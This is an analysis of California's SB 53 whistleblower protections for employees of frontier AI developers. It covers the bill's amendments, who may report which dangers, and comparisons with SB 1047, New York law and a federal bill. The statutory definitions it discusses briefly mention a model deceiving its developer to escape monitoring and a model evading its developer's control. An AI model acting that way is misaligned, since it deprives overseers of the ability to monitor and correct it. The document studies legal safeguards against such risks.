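The Senate Judiciary Committee received no timely opposition to SB 53, according to its analysis for an April 8 hearing, *SB 53* (2025). The committee approved the bill 13 to 0 and recommended it for the consent calendar, which is meant for uncontroversial bills. The full Senate passed it 37 to 0 on May 28, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

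The March version protected every employee of a company that had trained a model with at least $100 million of computing power. Employees could report that the company's activities posed a "critical risk", meaning more than 100 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. They could also report false or misleading statements about how the company managed such risks. The sponsors made the same argument as the Right to Warn letter, adding that in older industries a safety hazard usually does break some law. The bill imposed no safety duties of its own, so it would have been hard to argue that it repeated Section 1102.5.

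The experts published their final report in June, and Wiener turned the bill into a transparency law that drew on it. By July the trade associations were objecting. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, lists two groups against the bill and a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce that opposed it unless amended. The July version still protected all employees, and it barred developers from using contracts to silence outside organizations that helped them assess or manage catastrophic risk, or those organizations' employees. This rule covered firms that tested models for dangerous capabilities but not caterers, which addressed Anthropic's 2024 complaint that SB 1047 reached food vendors. One amendment that month widened the protections by lowering the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50.

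Most of the cuts came between September 2 and September 5, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Wiener's amendments removed contractors and limited the new protections to employees with particular safety duties. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), prepared for a September 11 hearing under the same title as the July analysis, points out that the change left red-teamers and auditors unprotected.

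Some members of the Assembly may not have noticed the changes to the whistleblower protections. The floor analysis they received, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), lists the removal of contractors among the recent amendments. But its summary of main provisions still uses the wording from the spring, describing protections for "an employee" who reports a "critical risk". The committee approved the amended bill 12 to 1, and Newsom signed it on September 29.

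Nobody has publicly taken responsibility for removing contractors from the bill's protections. In its September analysis, the committee attributed all the amendments to "opposition concerns". At the hearing, Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said the amendments came out of negotiations with the Governor's administration and stakeholders, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). When the San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener why contractors were removed, he said he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved. The Senate Rules Committee released letters sent to other committees but no direct communications with Wiener's office.

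Wiener's staff acknowledged talks with the trade group TechNet and "technical assistance" from Anthropic. Neither Anthropic's letter supporting SB 53 nor the newspaper's reporting ties the company to the amendment, though it had asked for the same cut in 2024. Sunny Gandhi, also of Encode, came closest to explaining the change, saying AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about bad publicity and the exposure of proprietary information.

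### Who can report, and what they can report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) enacted the protections in Sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code. They apply to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. SB 53 sets no minimum training cost, but some duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue.

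| | SB 1047, Section 22607 | SB 53, Section 1107.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People protected | Employees and officers, plus contractors and unpaid advisors working on critical risks | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Reportable danger | An unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk |
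| Reportable violations | Breaches of the bill's safety duties | Breaches of the act's transparency duties |
| Recipients | Attorney General, Labor Commissioner | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues able to investigate |
| Firms bound | Developers, their contractors and subcontractors | Frontier developers |
| Anonymous internal channel | Every developer | Large frontier developers |

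An employee's coverage depends on the meaning of "critical safety incident". The term includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred, loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) that causes injury or property damage. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

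LawAI notes that a court could read the definition broadly enough to include anyone who works on information security, since they help prevent theft of the model weights. A court could also read it narrowly, as covering only the safety team or only the part of that team that deals with catastrophic risks. Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, might have had to litigate whether he was covered. An engineer who trains models and discovers a danger by accident would have an even weaker claim.

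A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

- expert-level help from a model in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model acting without meaningful human oversight;
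- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 1047's damage threshold was half that of SB 53, and its definition also covered similar harms and cyberattacks for which a model only gave instructions. The July version of SB 53 included models that "assist in a cyberattack", but the enacted law covers only attacks by a model acting largely on its own. If a model helped a criminal group shut down a power grid, the danger would not, regardless of the death toll, qualify under the cyberattack heading.

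The change from "unreasonable risk" to "specific and substantial danger" probably makes reporting harder too. An employee could have argued under SB 1047 that a risk was unreasonable because the company had taken poor precautions. Under SB 53 she needs to identify a particular danger, and a general complaint about careless testing may not be enough. However, she does not have to show that the company behaved unreasonably.

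SB 53 is better drafted than SB 1047 on smaller models. Its Labor Code definition of catastrophic risk refers to any "foundation model", so a covered employee can report a danger from a company model below the computing threshold. SB 1047 was meant to allow this too, but its definition of critical harm was tied to covered models.

The limit to covered employees matters much less when an employee reports a violation of the law. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, called a frontier AI framework. If the company skips a test that the framework requires, it breaks the law, and Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports the violation. SB 53 expressly preserves that right. But Section 1102.5, unlike Section 1107.1, has an exception for trade secrets, so an employee outside the covered group takes a greater risk if she hands over confidential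 test results.

SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of a dangerous model, but SB 53 does not. A release violates SB 53 only if it breaks one of the act's transparency duties, which include following the company's own framework. An employee who reports any other dangerous release has to rely on the ground for reporting danger, which most of her colleagues cannot use. Employees would have needed that ground less often under SB 1047, and more of them could have used it.

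### Where reports go and what follows

SB 53 fills one serious gap in SB 1047 by protecting a covered employee who warns her manager about a danger that breaks no law. It also extends protection to disclosures made to federal authorities. In the Tech Policy Press article *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) asks whether those authorities include members of Congress, which the act does not settle. She also finds it unclear whether "the Attorney General" is California's or the federal one. It must be California's, because the act requires the same official to report to the state Legislature every year.

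Dropping the Labor Commissioner as a recipient probably matters little, because the commissioner has no special knowledge of AI and an employee can still report a violation of law to any government agency under Section 1102.5. The omission of the Office of Emergency Services from the recipients listed in Section 1107.1 is stranger, because developers must report critical safety incidents to that office and the public can report them too. A covered employee who told the office about a danger that broke no law would have no clear protection.

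SB 53 has stronger rules on contracts than SB 1047 did. A frontier developer may not enter into or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report, or enter into one that blocks a disclosure under Section 1102.5. Because the ban covers contracts, a company could no longer defend exit agreements like OpenAI's by arguing that they fell outside the "terms and conditions of employment". SB 53 still does not name former employees, and it leaves companies free to restrict public criticism. The San Francisco Public Press also complains that it does not address threats to cancel equity, though using such a threat to stop a report would appear to breach the ban.

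The anonymous internal channel keeps the monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors from SB 1047. It accepts only reports of dangers from catastrophic risk and violations of the act, so a company no longer has to process complaints about overtime pay through it. LawAI points out, however, that an employee may use the channel if she acts in good faith but is protected from retaliation only if she also had reasonable cause for her belief. If the company discovers who she is, she could lose her job over an honest but unreasonable report.

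An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, recover attorney's fees if she wins, and seek a quick court order on the same terms as under SB 1047. The burden of proof is the same as under Section 1102.5. Luskin objects that the section does not specify back pay or damages. LawAI expects a successful employee to receive damages, but considers the fine of up to $10,000 far too small to deter a company with $500 million in revenue. As with SB 1047, the fine may not apply when the employee reported a danger that broke no law. By contrast, a large developer that fails to follow its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million.

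The state also has less freedom to make a whistleblower's report public than it would have had under SB 1047. Reports by covered employees are exempt from California's public records law. The Attorney General may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or state agencies after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

### Whether the law is too narrow

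SB 53 protects covered employees who report a danger before or after it causes harm, as Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press. The newspaper's criticism, the harshest of the law, is that it mostly protects employees only after harm has occurred, which misreads it. Three of the four critical safety incidents do require actual harm, but they determine which employees are covered, not what those employees may report.

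The newspaper's complaint about who SB 53 leaves out is much stronger. It compared the bill with federal whistleblower laws for aviation, cars and railroads, and found that all of them protect contractors and people who report hazards that break no law. A California health care law covers patients as well as staff. These comparisons make Wiener's description of SB 53 as "a very bold new step" hard to accept, although protection for reporting such hazards was new for AI developers in California.

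The casualty threshold is unusual too. LawAI worries that employees will stay silent because they cannot calculate the harm from a novel risk, and notes that the wording excludes a risk of 49 deaths. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group that had supported an early draft, told the Public Press that a whistleblower would need a "crystal ball". An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger meets the definition, so Rosenberg overstates the difficulty. But an employee deciding whether to risk her career would know that the company's lawyers would contest every part of the definition.

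Gandhi defended a narrow law, arguing that wider protection would let more people misuse it and expose trade secrets. The argument has some merit for staff who know little about a model's risks, and LawAI accepts that people with safety duties are likely to make better-informed reports. But it is a poor reason to exclude red-teamers, who already see confidential results. The July clause on outside organizations covered only those doing risk work, so Wiener could have kept protection for testers without restoring it for unrelated contractors such as caterers.

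The trade associations argued instead that SB 53 "unnecessarily re-writes" whistleblower law for one industry. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association wrote this in a joint letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted in its September analysis. Objections that the protections repeated existing law were hard to find in 2024. The associations weakened their own objection by also writing that existing protections are "intentionally tied to actions that are illegal", which concedes that those protections do not cover lawful dangers.

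Neither of the letter's two examples fills the gap. Section 6310 of the Labor Code covers unsafe working conditions, which do not include a model that could help someone build a weapon. The letter also cites the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as protecting reports of dangers to public health, but that law's whistleblower section deals with corporate fraud. The associations had a better point about clarity, since researchers may well disagree about when an experimental model poses a substantial danger. A rule limited to illegal acts would be clearer, but it would not cover those dangers.

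### Since January 2026

As of early December 2026, nobody is publicly known to have used Section 1107.1 to report a danger or sue over retaliation. This is weak evidence that nobody has, because reports to the Attorney General are confidential and internal reports would normally stay inside the company. The first official figures should come in the Attorney General's annual summaries, which begin on January 1, 2027 and will contain only anonymized totals. The pool of possible users also started small. On January 26, 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one, though the number has probably grown as companies train bigger models.

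New York's legislature passed an AI safety bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025 with whistleblower protections for employees and contractors. By the time Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, the plan was to rely on the state's general whistleblower law instead, according to the San Francisco Public Press. That law already protects people who reasonably believe they are reporting "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". California's wording is almost identical, but New York's law has no casualty threshold and, as LawAI notes, also covers contractors. A special section for AI companies would therefore have repeated much more of existing law in New York than it did in California.

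Senator Grassley proposed a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. According to Luskin, it would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report a potential AI security vulnerability or violation in good faith, without requiring a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. It would also void agreements that force whistleblowers into private arbitration, which SB 53 permits. The bill was still a proposal when Luskin wrote in October 2025.

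Federal policy could also weaken SB 53. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI regulations. If a court struck down only SB 53's transparency duties, the whistleblower sections could survive, because the act's parts can stand separately. Covered employees could then still report dangers, but they would have no transparency violations to report.
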